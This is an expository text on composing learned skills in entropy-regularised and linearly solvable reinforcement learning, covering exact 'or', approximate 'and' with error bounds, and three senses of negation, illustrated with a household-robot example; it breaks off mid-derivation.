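# Negating learned skills in entropy-regularised and linearly solvable reinforcement learning

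## Soft value functions and three meanings of "not"

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns from experience to make a series of decisions that bring in as much reward as possible. Training is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to reuse its results. One way is composition, in which an agent that has learned several tasks solves a new one by applying a formula to what it has already learned, with no further training. For example, a robot that has learned to fetch a cup and to fetch a plate might combine the two skills to perform the task "fetch a cup or a plate".

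How well this works depends on the logical word. For "or" there is an exact formula under fairly strict conditions, and for "and" there is an approximation with a known error. For "not", putting a minus sign in front of what the agent has learned is in general wrong, though it is the natural guess. "Not" can also mean at least three different tasks, and a robot that solves one of them perfectly can fail at the other two.

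### States, rewards and values

The standard definitions, which Murphy (2024) sets out at length in *Reinforcement Learning*, are easiest to follow with a small example. A household robot starts in the hall and ends each run by parking. The kitchen is one move from the hall, and the garage is one move beyond the kitchen. A longer route from the hall to the garage goes through the garden, past the gate and up the drive, and takes four moves. The robot can drive through a room without parking in it.

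The state s is the robot's situation at a given moment, which here is its location. An action a is something the robot can do in that state. It can move to an adjoining place or, in the kitchen and the garage only, park. Parking puts the robot in a terminal state, which ends the run, or episode. Each action gives a numerical reward r(s, a). Suppose that every move gives −0.1, parking in the kitchen gives 1 and parking in the garage gives 0. The task is then to park in the kitchen without unnecessary moves. The dynamics are the rule for which state follows which action. They are deterministic here because a move always succeeds, and would be stochastic if a door sometimes jammed. A policy π gives the probability of each action in each state.

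The agent maximises its expected total reward over the whole run. Many authors multiply a reward that arrives t steps from now by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so that earlier reward counts for more. Murphy gives the example of a short corridor with a reward of 1 at one end and no penalty for moving. With γ = 1, an agent in the middle has no reason to prefer either direction, since it can turn round later and collect the same reward. With γ = 0.9, the best action in each of the three cells is worth 1, 0.9 or 0.81, depending on the distance to the goal, so the agent takes the direct route. The household robot will also use γ = 0.9.

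Two functions summarise what an agent can expect. The state value V(s) is the expected total from state s onwards. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected total if the agent takes action a first and then carries on with its policy. For the best possible policy, the two satisfy the Bellman equation:

V(s) = max over a of Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over the states the action might lead to. The equation replaces a sum over the whole future with one step and a stored number. In the kitchen the robot does best to park at once, so V(kitchen) = 1, and moving there from the hall is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.80. From the garden the best plan is to turn back to the hall, so V(garden) = −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.62, and moving from the hall to the garden is worth only Q = −0.1 + 0.9 × 0.62 = 0.46. Once the agent has these Q values, it can pick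 the action with the largest one without further planning. This is why Q is worth keeping after training and why people try to combine Q functions.

### A price for leaving the default

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning adds one term. The agent has a default way of behaving, the reference policy π₀, and pays to depart from it. As van Niekerk, James and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Value Functions in Reinforcement Learning*, write it, the expected reward at each step becomes

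E[r(s, a)] − τ KL(π ‖ π₀)

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a)), measures how far π is from π₀. It is zero when the two agree and positive otherwise, and it is infinite if π ever takes an action that π₀ never takes. The temperature τ, a positive number, sets how heavily the divergence is penalised. Van Niekerk and colleagues point out that the penalty lets an agent keep several good ways of doing a task instead of settling on one, and lets a designer put prior knowledge into π₀, for example from expert demonstrations. The penalty is useful for composition because it replaces the maximum in the Bellman equation with a smooth expression that can be manipulated algebraically.

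The derivation takes a few lines. In a given state, the agent has to choose probabilities π(a) that maximise Σ π(a) Q(s, a) − τ KL(π ‖ π₀). Let N be the average of exp(Q(s, a)/τ) when π₀ picks the action, and define a new policy μ by

μ(a) = π₀(a) exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / N

Writing out KL(π ‖ μ) and rearranging shows that the quantity to maximise equals

τ log N − τ KL(π ‖ μ)

The first term does not depend on π at all. The second is never positive, and reaches zero only when π = μ. So μ is the unique best policy, and its value is τ log N. This gives the soft Bellman equation:

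V(s) = τ log E[exp(Q(s, a)/τ)], with a drawn from π₀

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s′)]

Its solution V is the soft value function. The optimal policy is proportional to π₀(a) exp(Q(s, a)/τ), which is a Boltzmann distribution. It shifts the agent's default policy π₀ towards actions with high Q, more strongly when τ is small.

A one-step example shows the tilt. The robot starts on the threshold between the kitchen and the garage and parks on one side, with no further moves. Parking on the kitchen side is worth 1, and parking on the garage side is worth 0. The table gives the optimal policy's probability of choosing the kitchen for two reference policies, one that picks each side half the time and one that picks the kitchen a tenth of the time.

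| Temperature τ | Chance of kitchen, reference 50% | Soft value, reference 50% | Chance of kitchen, reference 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.995% | 0.93 | 99.96% |
| 0.5 | 88% | 0.72 | 45% |
| 1 | 73% | 0.62 | 23% |
| 5 | 55% | 0.52 | 12% |

The soft value always lies between the average of Q under π₀, which is 0.5 for the even reference, and the maximum of Q. At high temperature the robot stays close to its default, and the soft value falls towards the average. At low temperature the robot is close to greedy, whatever its default. As τ goes to 0, the soft value rises to the maximum, and van Niekerk and colleagues prove that the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

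Conventions vary between papers, and some of the differences matter. Adamczyk, Makarenko and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Optimal Value Function in Compositional Reinforcement Learning*, write β for 1/τ and use a discount factor below 1. Van Niekerk and colleagues use no discount, rely on terminal states to keep totals finite, and assume that the value of any policy that might never reach one is unbounded below. Murphy derives the soft value with a plain entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty. This replaces the average over actions in the formula above with a sum, which raises the result by τ log n for n actions. For the robot on the threshold at τ = 1, the soft value is then 1.31, more than the best outcome is worth, instead of 0.62. The extra constant is harmless in a single choice. Over a run of variable length, however, the agent receives it again at every step and so gains by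 taking longer, which does not happen with the KL form.

### Linearly solvable problems

The second setting is older and starts from control theory. Todorov (2009), in *Efficient computation of optimal actions*, removed the list of actions altogether. The agent chooses the probabilities of the next state directly, and pays a KL cost for moving them away from the passive dynamics p(x′|x), which describe what the system does when nobody controls it. The passive dynamics play the part of the reference policy. A problem of this kind is linearly solvable, for a reason that appears after one change of variable. Define the desirability of a state as the exponentiated value:

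z(x) = exp(V(x)/τ)

Without discounting, the Bellman equation then becomes

z(x) = exp(r(x)/τ) Σ p(x′|x) z(x′)

The maximum is gone and each unknown z appears to the first power, so this is a set of simultaneous linear equations. The terminal rewards fix z at the terminal states. (Todorov writes costs in place of rewards and sets τ = 1.) Solving the equations takes about as much work as half a step of policy iteration, which alternates between evaluating a policy and improving it. Todorov found linear equations for all the usual ways of adding up reward except discounting, where z is raised to a power.

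His simplest example is a coin toss. Heads has a cost of 1, tails has no cost, and the passive dynamics are a fair toss. The agent can bias the coin by any amount, and the optimal bias leaves heads with probability 0.27. This corresponds to the τ = 1 row of the table. Ruling out heads completely would incur a KL cost of log 2, or about 0.69, while the optimal bias has a total cost of 0.38.

In a deterministic world where each action leads to a different next state, choosing action probabilities is equivalent to choosing next-state probabilities, so the two settings largely coincide. They differ in a noisy world because Todorov's agent can change the noise itself, subject to a penalty, while an ordinary entropy-regularised agent can only choose among actions whose noise is fixed. Results for stochastic linearly solvable problems therefore need not carry over to stochastic reinforcement learning.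 Van Niekerk and colleagues, who work with the desirability of an action, Z(s, a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ), assume deterministic dynamics in their composition results.

### What composition is for

A base skill is a task the agent has already solved and whose optimal value function it can reuse. Zero-shot composition means computing the value function or policy for a new task from those of base skills, with no further training. When the composition formula is only approximate, the usual measure of the resulting loss is regret, which is the value the agent loses by following the composed policy instead of the optimal policy for the new task.

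The tasks in this literature share states, actions and dynamics and differ only in reward. Todorov, in *Compositionality of optimal control laws*, and van Niekerk and colleagues also require the rewards to differ only at terminal states. The robot's reward for parking in a given place can therefore change between tasks, but its penalty for moving must stay the same. Adamczyk and colleagues let the reward change anywhere and allow stochastic dynamics, but in this more general setting they get bounds rather than the exact formulas the others obtain.

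The motive is mostly to reduce training. Murphy mentions a robot hand that needed 100 years of simulated experience to learn to manipulate a Rubik's cube. Van Niekerk and colleagues give the example of a warehouse robot that can already pack various objects and is given a new one. It should only have to learn to pack the new object and add that skill to the rest, without retraining from scratch. Their experiments use a small video game with six objects, and each base skill took 1.5 million steps to train. Six objects allow 63 different tasks of the form "collect any one of these". Training each task separately at that rate would take about 95 million steps, but it takes only 9 million to train six single-object skills, which a formula for "or" can then combine.

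Negation further increases the number of tasks that learned skills can cover. In *A Boolean Task Algebra For Reinforcement Learning*, Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman (2020) used a building of four rooms and two base tasks, "reach a top room" and "reach a left room". Combining those skills with only "and" and "or" yields four tasks, none of which sends the agent to the bottom-right room. Adding "not" covers all sixteen subsets of the rooms. In general, k base skills can give up to 2 to the power 2ᵏ tasks with negation. A negation that worked without training would be very useful, which may be why it is tempting to assume that a minus sign is enough.

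### Reversal, complement and prohibition

Suppose the household robot has learned "park in the kitchen" and its owner now wants "not the kitchen".

Reversal replaces the reward r with −r everywhere. Adamczyk and colleagues call this operation the NOT gate, and the negated value function is only a lower bound on the true one. For the robot, parking in the kitchen now brings −1 and parking in the garage still brings 0, but each move now earns 0.1 because the penalty for moving has also changed sign. With τ = 0, as in all the figures that follow, the best policy is never to park, because moving forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1 and every way of ending the run is worth less. Nothing in the reversed reward discourages driving through the kitchen, so one optimal policy is to move back and forth between the hall and the kitchen forever, which keeps the robot in the kitchen half the time even though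 its owner asked for "not the kitchen".

The complement swaps good and bad outcomes and leaves the rest of the task unchanged. Nangue Tasse and colleagues define the new reward as highest + lowest − r, where "highest" and "lowest" are the largest and smallest rewards that any task in the family gives at that point. For parking these are 1 and 0, so parking in the kitchen now earns 0 and parking in the garage earns 1. Every task in the family gives −0.1 for a move, so the formula leaves that reward unchanged. The robot drives through the kitchen to the garage and parks, which is worth 0.62. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof (2026), in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra*, express the same idea with sets. A task is a set of desired goals, and its negation is the set of all other goals. If the house had ten parking places, the complement of "park in the kitchen"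 would be "park in any of the other nine", and the robot would choose the one it could reach with the smallest total penalty.

Reversal and complement agree when moves carry no penalty, nothing is discounted and every run is certain to end, which probably helps explain why people confuse them. The robot's total under the complement is then always exactly 1 more than its total under reversal, and because no choice can affect that difference, the best policy is the same for both. A penalty of 0.1 per move is enough to make them disagree.

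Prohibition requires that certain states or actions never occur, whatever else the agent is doing. "Never enter the kitchen" is a condition on the whole route, but it doesn't give the robot a goal, so it has to accompany some other task. If that task is parking in the garage, with the same rewards as in the complement, the robot can no longer take the short cut through the kitchen. It goes round by the garden and the drive instead, and its run is worth 0.31, compared with 0.62 for the complement.

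| Task | Each move | Park in kitchen | Park in garage | Best run from the hall | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base skill: park in the kitchen | −0.1 | 1 | 0 | Drive to the kitchen, park | 0.80 |
| Reversal | +0.1 | −1 | 0 | Keep moving, never park | 1.00 |
| Complement | −0.1 | 0 | 1 | Through the kitchen to the garage, park | 0.62 |
| Garage task with the kitchen prohibited | −0.1 | Not allowed | 1 | Round by the garden to the garage, park | 0.31 |

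These are different tasks with different optimal behaviour, and a method that gets one right may get the others wrong. Prohibition differs from the other two because they are reward functions, and any reward function can trade one thing against another. A penalty of 5 for entering the kitchen imitates the prohibition in the case above, but it fails once parking in the garage is worth more than about 31.5, because the time saved by the short cut then outweighs the penalty. A temporal logic can express the prohibition directly, with an operator that means "always". Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof describe a framework called Skill Machines that accepts tasks in such a logic and adds a record of violated constraints to the agent's state. Without some such record, a robot in the garage could not tell whether it had come through the kitchen, because its position is the same either way.

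The temperature widens the gap. The optimal entropy-regularised policy is proportional to π₀ exp(Q/τ), and the exponential of a finite number is never zero. So at any positive temperature, every action that the reference policy allows keeps some probability, however bad it is. At τ = 0.1, for example, the robot on the threshold, whose reference policy is even, still parks on the wrong side about once in 22,000 runs. But actions that the reference policy rules out stay ruled out. Todorov explicitly requires the agent to give probability zero to any transition that has probability zero under the passive dynamics, however large the reward.

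## Why "A or B" can be composed exactly

Saxe, Earle and Rosman (2016), in *Hierarchy through Composition with Linearly Solvable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that in ordinary reinforcement learning, adding the rewards of two tasks does not in general add their value functions. This is because the Bellman equation takes a maximum over actions, and the best action for one task may be a poor one for the other. Converting the values of a linearly solvable problem into desirabilities removes this maximum and makes the equations linear, and exact composition for "or" follows from that linearity.

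### From the terminal states to every state

Todorov separates the states where a run continues, which he calls interior states, from the terminal states on the boundary. Write z_I for the list of desirabilities at the interior states and z_B for the list at the terminal states. The linear Bellman equation then becomes

z_I = M z_I + N z_B

For two interior states x and x′, the entry of the matrix M is exp(r(x)/τ) p(x′|x). The matrix N has the same entries for moves from an interior state to a terminal one. The terminal rewards fix z_B, so only z_I is unknown. In Todorov's setting, multiplying any vector by M again and again shrinks it to zero. So the agent can start from any guess for z_I and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the numbers settle. The answer is

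z_I = (1 − M)⁻¹ N z_B

where 1 stands for the identity matrix.

Now take several tasks with the same passive dynamics, the same running rewards and the same terminal states, which differ only in their terminal rewards. M and N are the same for all of them, and only z_B changes. If the terminal desirabilities of a new task are a weighted sum of those of the old tasks, its desirabilities at every other state must be the same weighted sum. In terms of rewards, the condition on the new task is

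r(x) = τ log Σ wₖ exp(rₖ(x)/τ) at every terminal state x

and Todorov's composition theorem says that its value function is then

V(x) = τ log Σ wₖ exp(Vₖ(x)/τ) at every state x

The formula is a soft maximum. It counts as "or" because a terminal state is good for the new task if it is good for at least one of the old ones. The components need not be positive, as long as their weighted sum is positive at every terminal state.

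The household robot can serve as an example if it does not discount and has a positive temperature, say τ = 0.5. Its reference policy chooses uniformly among the moves and parking options available at each place. (Todorov attaches running rewards to states, so strictly the robot should also lose 0.1 on the step in which it parks. Raising both parking rewards by 0.1 cancels this.) One base skill earns 1 for parking in the kitchen and 0 for parking in the garage, and the other earns the reverse. The table gives the desirabilities for both skills and for their equally weighted composite.

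| Place | z, kitchen skill | z, garage skill | z, composite | Share of kitchen skill in the composite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 1.83 | 0.97 | 1.40 | 65% |
| Kitchen | 3.38 | 1.52 | 2.45 | 69% |
| Garage | 1.52 | 3.38 | 2.45 | 31% |
| Drive | 0.97 | 1.83 | 1.40 | 35% |
| Gate | 0.84 | 1.10 | 0.97 | 44% |
| Garden | 1.10 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 56% |

Solving "park in the kitchen or the garage" from scratch gives the same composite column. With weights of one half, the terminal condition makes each parking place in this task worth 0.5 log((e² + 1)/2), or about 0.72, instead of 1. This does not change the best behaviour, because every run ends exactly once, so multiplying all the weights by a constant adds the same amount to the value of every state. Todorov does not require the weights to add up to one, and weights of about 0.88 each would make both places worth 1.

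### Mixing the controllers

The agent also needs to know what to do. For a single task, the best next-state probabilities are proportional to p(x′|x) z(x′), so the agent favours moves that its passive dynamics make likely and that lead somewhere desirable. Substituting the weighted sum for z and collecting terms gives

u(x′|x) = Σ mₖ(x) uₖ(x′|x), with mₖ(x) = wₖ zₖ(x) / Σ wⱼ zⱼ(x)

Here uₖ is the best controller for task k. The composite controller mixes these controllers in proportions that depend on where the agent is. The last column of the table gives the proportions for the robot. In the hall, the kitchen skill moves to the kitchen 76% of the time, and the garage skill moves there 64% of the time because the short cut to the garage runs through the kitchen. Mixing them 65 to 35 gives 72%, exactly the best figure for the composite task.

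Todorov tried this on a model of a two-jointed arm with about 20 million states, where solving one reaching task took less than two minutes. Mixing the controllers for two targets produced one that heads for either target depending on where the hand starts, and that can switch targets if something knocks the hand off course. He also combined tasks with a quadratic final cost and Gaussian noise, which have a closed-form solution. The composite tasks do not have a quadratic cost, but the formula still gives their exact solution. With seven targets spaced evenly along a line, the composite cost is flat across the stretch they cover. The controller pushes the state into that stretch and then does nothing, which saves energy.

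How many base skills does an agent need? Esterhuysen and Jonsson (2026), in *The Terminal Representation in Reinforcement Learning*, prove that one for each terminal state is enough to solve the problem for any terminal rewards at all. Each base task gives a reward of 0 at its own terminal state and minus infinity at the others. The solutions are the columns of (1 − M)⁻¹ N, which Esterhuysen and Jonsson call the terminal representation and which an agent can learn from experience under the reference policy. For the robot in the hall, the two entries are 0.234 for the kitchen and 0.099 for the garage. Its desirability for any pair of parking rewards is therefore

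z(hall) = 0.234 exp(r_kitchen/τ) + 0.099 exp(r_garage/τ)

With fewer base skills, the formula can't compose some tasks exactly. For these, Saxe and colleagues suggest choosing the weights that come closest to the desired terminal desirabilities while keeping the total non-negative, which gives an approximate answer. In their own example the composition is exact, and a simulated arm that had learned to reach individual points could reach anywhere inside a rectangle with no further training.

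### Averaging over whole runs

The linear equation can also be unrolled, and the result is the most useful formula in the subject. The desirability of a state is exp(r/τ) times the average desirability of the next state. Replace the next state's desirability with its own equation, then do the same for the state after that, and continue until every run has reached a terminal state. The factors exp(r/τ) along a run multiply together, so their exponents add up. Todorov obtains an average over complete runs, which in terms of value is

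V(s) = τ log E[exp(G/τ)]

where G is the total reward along a path from s, including the terminal reward, and the average is over paths that follow the reference policy. This will be called the path formula. No maximum appears in it, even though V is the value of the best policy. An agent can therefore estimate an optimal value by behaving in its default way many times and averaging exp(G/τ).

In the kitchen task, the robot's direct run from the hall is to drive to the kitchen and park. The reference policy produces this run one time in six, and its total reward is 0.9, so it contributes exp(0.9/0.5)/6, or 1.01, to the hall's desirability of 1.83. All the other runs together contribute the remaining 0.82, including 0.17 from one in which the robot first goes into the garden and back.

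The best policy takes each path with a probability equal to that path's share of the total of these contributions, so the robot takes the direct run 55% of the time. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) derives the same distribution by treating the exponential of each reward as the probability that the step was "optimal", then calculating how likely each path is given that every step was optimal. When the dynamics are deterministic, this weights each feasible path by the exponential of its total reward.

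We can split exp(G/τ) into a factor for the running rewards, which all the tasks share, and a factor for the terminal reward. If the terminal factor is a weighted sum of the tasks' terminal factors, the average of exp(G/τ) is the same weighted sum of the tasks' averages. The same argument applies to the path probabilities. If the robot in the hall chooses at random at the outset, taking the kitchen skill with probability 65% and the garage skill with probability 35%, and sticks to its choice until it parks, its runs will have exactly the same probabilities as those of the composite controller. The two methods differ only if something outside the model interferes, such as a person who carries the robot to the drive. The composite controller would then adjust its proportions to the new position, while the robot that had already chosen would keep to its original skill.

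The split also explains why the running rewards must agree. If they differ, a weighted sum of the exponentials still corresponds to a total reward for each complete path, but in general no rewards for individual steps add up to that total. Adamczyk and colleagues let rewards differ anywhere, so they do not expect exact solutions.

Later results depend on the path formula. Without discounting, it holds for linearly solvable problems, however random their passive dynamics are, and for entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with deterministic dynamics. In both cases, runs must end and the average must be finite.

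The formula fails under discounting because the next state's desirability then enters the Bellman equation raised to the power γ, as Todorov shows. For γ below 1, the power of an average is at least as large as the average of the powers, so in a deterministic world the path formula with discounted totals can only underestimate the true soft value. Noise that the agent cannot influence has the opposite effect and makes the formula overestimate. Levine mentions a standard device that replaces discounting with a chance of 1 − γ that the run ends at each step. The formula still fails, because this device makes the dynamics random. In a linearly solvable problem, the agent could also accept a penalty to make the early ending less likely, which changes the task.

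### The same result for actions

Van Niekerk and colleagues carried the theorem over to agents that choose actions. Their conditions are that

- the dynamics are deterministic and all the tasks share them,
- the tasks have the same terminal states and differ in reward only there,
- there is no discounting, and
- the weights are non-negative and add up to one.

If the terminal reward of the new task is τ log Σ wₖ exp(rₖ(s, a)/τ), then its optimal action values are

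Q(s, a) = τ log Σ wₖ exp(Qₖ(s, a)/τ)

The proof works with Z(s, a), the desirability of an action. In a deterministic world, taking action a in state s leads to one known next state s′. Exponentiating the soft Bellman equation then gives

Z(s, a) = exp(r(s, a)/τ) E[Z(s′, a′)], with a′ drawn from π₀

At a terminal state, Q is the reward, so the weighted sum holds there by assumption. Because the right-hand side is linear in Z, the weighted sum also holds at every other state, as it did for Todorov. The equation must also have only one solution, since otherwise the weighted sum might not be the optimum. Van Niekerk and colleagues prove separately that the solution is unique, using their assumption about policies that might never finish.

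The argument uses determinism only once. If outcomes are random, Q(s, a) contains the average of V(s′), and the exponential of that average is a geometric mean of the desirabilities. Unlike an ordinary average, a geometric mean is not linear in the desirabilities, so the equation is no longer linear.

Van Niekerk and colleagues' method is practical for larger problems than Todorov's. Todorov's linearly solvable version requires the passive dynamics as a matrix with a row and a column for every state. The newer method needs only the Q functions, which a neural network can learn from images.

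### The maximum as a limit

As τ goes to 0, the composite becomes

Q(s, a) = max over k of Qₖ(s, a)

for the task whose terminal reward is the largest of the rₖ. Van Niekerk and colleagues derive this from their theorem. The weights drop out, as long as none of them is zero, because a weight of w has the same effect as adding τ log w to the corresponding Q. At τ = 1, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 favour one task by 2.2, which is more than twice the reward for reaching a goal worth 1. At τ = 0.01 they favour it by 0.022, which is less than the cost of one move at 0.1. An agent that wants to express preferences between goals through the weights must therefore put up with some randomness in its behaviour.

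The maximum can also be derived directly. In a deterministic world, each plan leads to one path with one ending. The best value for "A or B" is the maximum over paths of the running reward plus the better of the two terminal rewards. The agent can get the same value by first picking the task and then the best path for it, so the value of "A or B" is the larger of the two tasks' values. This remains exact with a discount factor, although the formula at positive temperature does not. With the robot's original discount of 0.9, the two skills are worth 0.80 and 0.62 from the hall, and a task that gives a reward of 1 for either parking place is worth 0.80.

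Van Niekerk and colleagues tested the maximum in their video game. At the start of each episode, the game randomly places the agent and the six objects, a square and a circle in each of three colours. The agent moves one step at a time in four directions, loses 0.1 per step, and earns 1 when it collects a correct object, which ends the episode. The random placement is consistent with the assumption of determinism because it happens before the agent first acts. Two networks learned from images of 84 by 84 pixels, one to collect purple objects and the other to collect blue ones. For the task Purple Or Blue, the agent took the larger of the two networks' outputs for each action, with no further training.

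In the sample runs, the agent took the shortest path to any purple or blue object. Van Niekerk and colleagues also ran 50,000 episodes and compared the composite's returns with those of an agent that used only the purple skill or only the blue one. They published the returns as box plots and gave no numbers in the text. The comparison can show whether composing is better than reusing one skill. It does not measure how far the composite falls short of the best possible return, because it does not include a network trained directly on Purple Or Blue. The theorem assumes exact Q functions, but a network only approximates them, and taking the maximum carries its errors into the composite.

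The game also departs slightly from the theorem as van Niekerk and colleagues describe it, because its tasks have different terminal states. An episode of the purple task ends at purple objects, and an episode of the blue task ends at blue objects. This should not matter here, because the nearest target for Purple Or Blue is either the nearest purple object or the nearest blue one.

Two further experiments used the same game. In one, van Niekerk and colleagues combined "beige square" with "purple circle" at τ = 1 and moved the weight from one to the other in steps of 0.05, to vary how often the agent collected each. In the other, they took the maximum of the blue, beige and purple skills and let the episode continue after each success, and the agent went on to collect all the objects greedily. They also report, as an informal observation, that learning a task with several good solutions directly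 can be hard. Too much regularisation makes the policy very random, and too little makes it settle on one solution before it has explored the rest. Learning single goals and composing them avoids the problem. (For "and", they averaged the Q functions instead, which is only approximate.)

### Noise that the agent must accept

Van Niekerk and colleagues show with a small counterexample that they cannot drop the assumption of determinism. An agent chooses one of three actions and ends up in a red, purple or blue state. One task gives a reward of 1 for purple, the other gives 1 for blue, and both give 0 for any other state.

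| Action | Red | Purple | Blue | Larger of the two Q values | True value for "purple or blue" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| c | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

The composed policy chooses a or b and earns 0.9 on average. The best action is c, which never fails at "A or B". Neither base skill favours c, because it succeeds at each task only half the time. Composing "or" exactly requires knowing whether an action's failures at one task are successes at the other, but the Q values only measure how often it succeeds at each task separately.

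The regret is 0.1 with these numbers, but it can be much larger with others. Suppose there are ten goals, and one action leads to each of them with probability 0.1. Ten other actions each reach a single goal with probability 0.11 and otherwise fail. The maximum is 0.11 for each of these ten actions and 0.1 for the first, so the composed policy earns 0.11 when it could have earned 1.

Todorov's theorem has no such restriction. It allows any amount of randomness in the passive dynamics because the agent can change the noise at a penalty. Suppose that the row for action a gives the passive dynamics of a linearly solvable problem with τ = 1. The desirability of the agent's position is then the average of exp(r/τ) over the outcomes, which is linear in exp(r/τ). Composing the two tasks with equal weights gives a value of 0.573, the same as solving the composite task directly. For an ordinary agent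 that must take action a and cannot change its outcome probabilities, the composition formula gives 0.510, while the true value is 0.558.

For a more extreme example, let τ = 1 and suppose that an event has a value of 10 with probability 0.01 and −10 otherwise. An ordinary agent, which cannot reshape the noise, should value the event at −9.8. In a linearly solvable problem, its value is log E[exp(V)], or about 5.4. That is correct for Todorov's agent, which can make the good outcome certain for a KL penalty of log 100, or about 4.6, leaving 5.4 of the original 10. For an ordinary agent, 5.4 is far too high. Levine warns that an agent that relies on this calculation in a noisy world will take extreme risks for a small chance of a high reward.

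### Which problems have the linear equation

Bhole, Mahmoudi Filabadi and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Entropy Regularization in Optimal Control*, put all these cases into one family. They consider problems with a fixed number of steps in which the agent plans with two separate KL penalties. One, with weight τ, is for departing from the reference policy. The other, with weight σ, is for imagining transition probabilities that differ from the true ones. In the notation used here, the Bellman equation of an optimistic planner is

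exp(V(s)/τ) = E[ (E[exp((r(s, a) + V(s′))/σ)])^(σ/τ) ]

where the inner average is over next states under the true dynamics and the outer one is over actions under the reference policy. The exponent σ/τ stands in the way of linearity, much as γ did under discounting. If σ = τ, the exponent is 1 and the equation is linear in exp(V/τ). Bhole and colleagues prove that the path formula and exact composition then follow, with the composite policy again a mixture of the component policies.

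Ordinary entropy-regularised reinforcement learning is the other extreme, with σ infinite and the agent required to plan with the true dynamics. Noise in those dynamics makes the equation non-linear. If the dynamics are deterministic, the inner average has only one term and σ cancels out, which is why van Niekerk and colleagues' theorem holds. A cautious planner, which assumes transitions worse than the true ones, has a negative σ. Because τ is positive, σ can then never equal τ, so no cautious planner in this family allows exact composition when the dynamics are noisy.

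| Problem | What the agent can do about noise | Exact "or" at positive temperature? |
|---|---|---|
| Linearly solvable, no discounting | Reshape it at a KL cost | Yes |
| Entropy-regularised, deterministic, no discounting | There is none | Yes |
| Optimistic planning with σ = τ, no discounting | Plan as if it could reshape it | Yes, for the optimistic objective |
| Entropy-regularised, stochastic | Accept it | Not in general |
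| Discounted versions of the above | As above | Not in general |

In the third row, the agent assumes the favourable transitions, but the true ones apply when it acts. Its composite policy is exactly optimal for an objective that most designers of a robot in a noisy house would not choose.

Some agents with ordinary actions can still do what Todorov's agent does. Esterhuysen and Jonsson require that, for any reweighting of the next states the default policy can reach, some policy produces the resulting probabilities. The KL penalty must also apply to the next-state probabilities instead of the action probabilities. Deterministic worlds meet the first condition. The agent in the counterexample does not, because no mixture of its three actions reaches purple more than 80% of the time.

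## Why "A and B" is approximated, and how closely

A place is good for "A and B" only if it is good for both tasks, so the natural reward for the new task is the smaller of the two old rewards. The method that makes "or" exact does not work for "and", because the smaller of two desirabilities is generally not a weighted sum of them with fixed weights. The usual substitute is an average, which involves two separate approximations.

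### Two approximations

One approximation changes the task. It replaces the reward min(r_A, r_B) with (r_A + r_B)/2. The other concerns the solution of that changed task. It estimates the optimal Q function for the average reward by averaging the Q functions of the two base skills:

Q_avg(s, a) = (Q_A(s, a) + Q_B(s, a))/2

*Composable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Haarnoja, Pong and colleagues, 2018) proposed this for robots that must meet several objectives at once.

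Scoring "A and B" by the average of the two tasks' values instead of the minimum can change what the agent should do. Suppose the kitchen is worth 3 for task A and 0 for task B, while the garage is worth 1 for both. The garage is better under the minimum, by 1 to 0, but the kitchen is better under the average, by 1.5 to 1, because its high value for A makes up for its zero value for B.

Averaging the Q functions causes a different kind of error. An example is combining the household robot's two skills, "park in the kitchen" and "park in the garage", with γ = 0.9 and τ = 0. No run can end in both places, so this is a hard case for "and". The table gives four values for moving from the hall to the kitchen.

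| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| True value when the reward is the minimum | −0.10 |
| True value when the reward is the average | 0.35 |
| Smaller of the two skills' Q values | 0.62 |
| Average of the two skills' Q values | 0.71 |

Changing the task adds 0.45 to the value, and averaging the Q functions adds another 0.36. In this example, changing the task does not harm the robot's behaviour, because the best plan under either reward is to drive to the kitchen and park. Averaging does harm it, because in both the kitchen and the garage the averaged Q function assigns 0.5 to parking and 0.71 to moving to the other room. The robot therefore moves back and forth between the two rooms forever, which is worth −1.

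The error arises because each Q function is computed as if the robot will follow that skill from then on. The garage skill's Q function gives the move to the garage a high value because the robot would then park there. The kitchen skill's Q function penalises the move only slightly because the robot would come straight back. The average includes the value of both continuations, though the robot can carry out only one.

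The second error disappears when only the next reward counts (γ = 0), because Q is then the immediate reward and the average of the Q functions is exact. *Lever* (2026), which describes a system for reusing stored policies, focuses on this case in its main experiments. When γ is above 0, finding the exact Q function requires solving the Bellman equation for the composed task.

### A bound on the shortfall

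Haarnoja and colleagues proved that, at positive temperature, the average is never too low and is too high by at most a computable amount. If Q* is the optimal Q function for the average reward, then

Q_avg(s, a) ≥ Q*(s, a) ≥ Q_avg(s, a) − C(s, a)

The quantity C depends on how much the two skills' policies, π_A and π_B, disagree. The measure of disagreement is the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give the general formula, which for order 1/2 becomes

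D(π_A, π_B) = −2 log Σ √(π_A(a) π_B(a))

This is the only order at which the divergence is the same in both directions. For an agent with two actions, some values are:

| Policy A | Policy B | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.1) | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.22 |
| (0.9, 0.1) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1.02 |
| (0.99, 0.01) | (0.01, 0.99) | 3.23 |
| (1, 0) | (0, 1) | Infinite |

In the third row, each square root is √0.09 = 0.3, the sum is 0.6, and −2 log 0.6 is about 1.02.

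The divergence enters through the soft maximum. Each skill's policy is π₀ exp((Q − V)/τ), so the soft value of Q_avg in any state works out as

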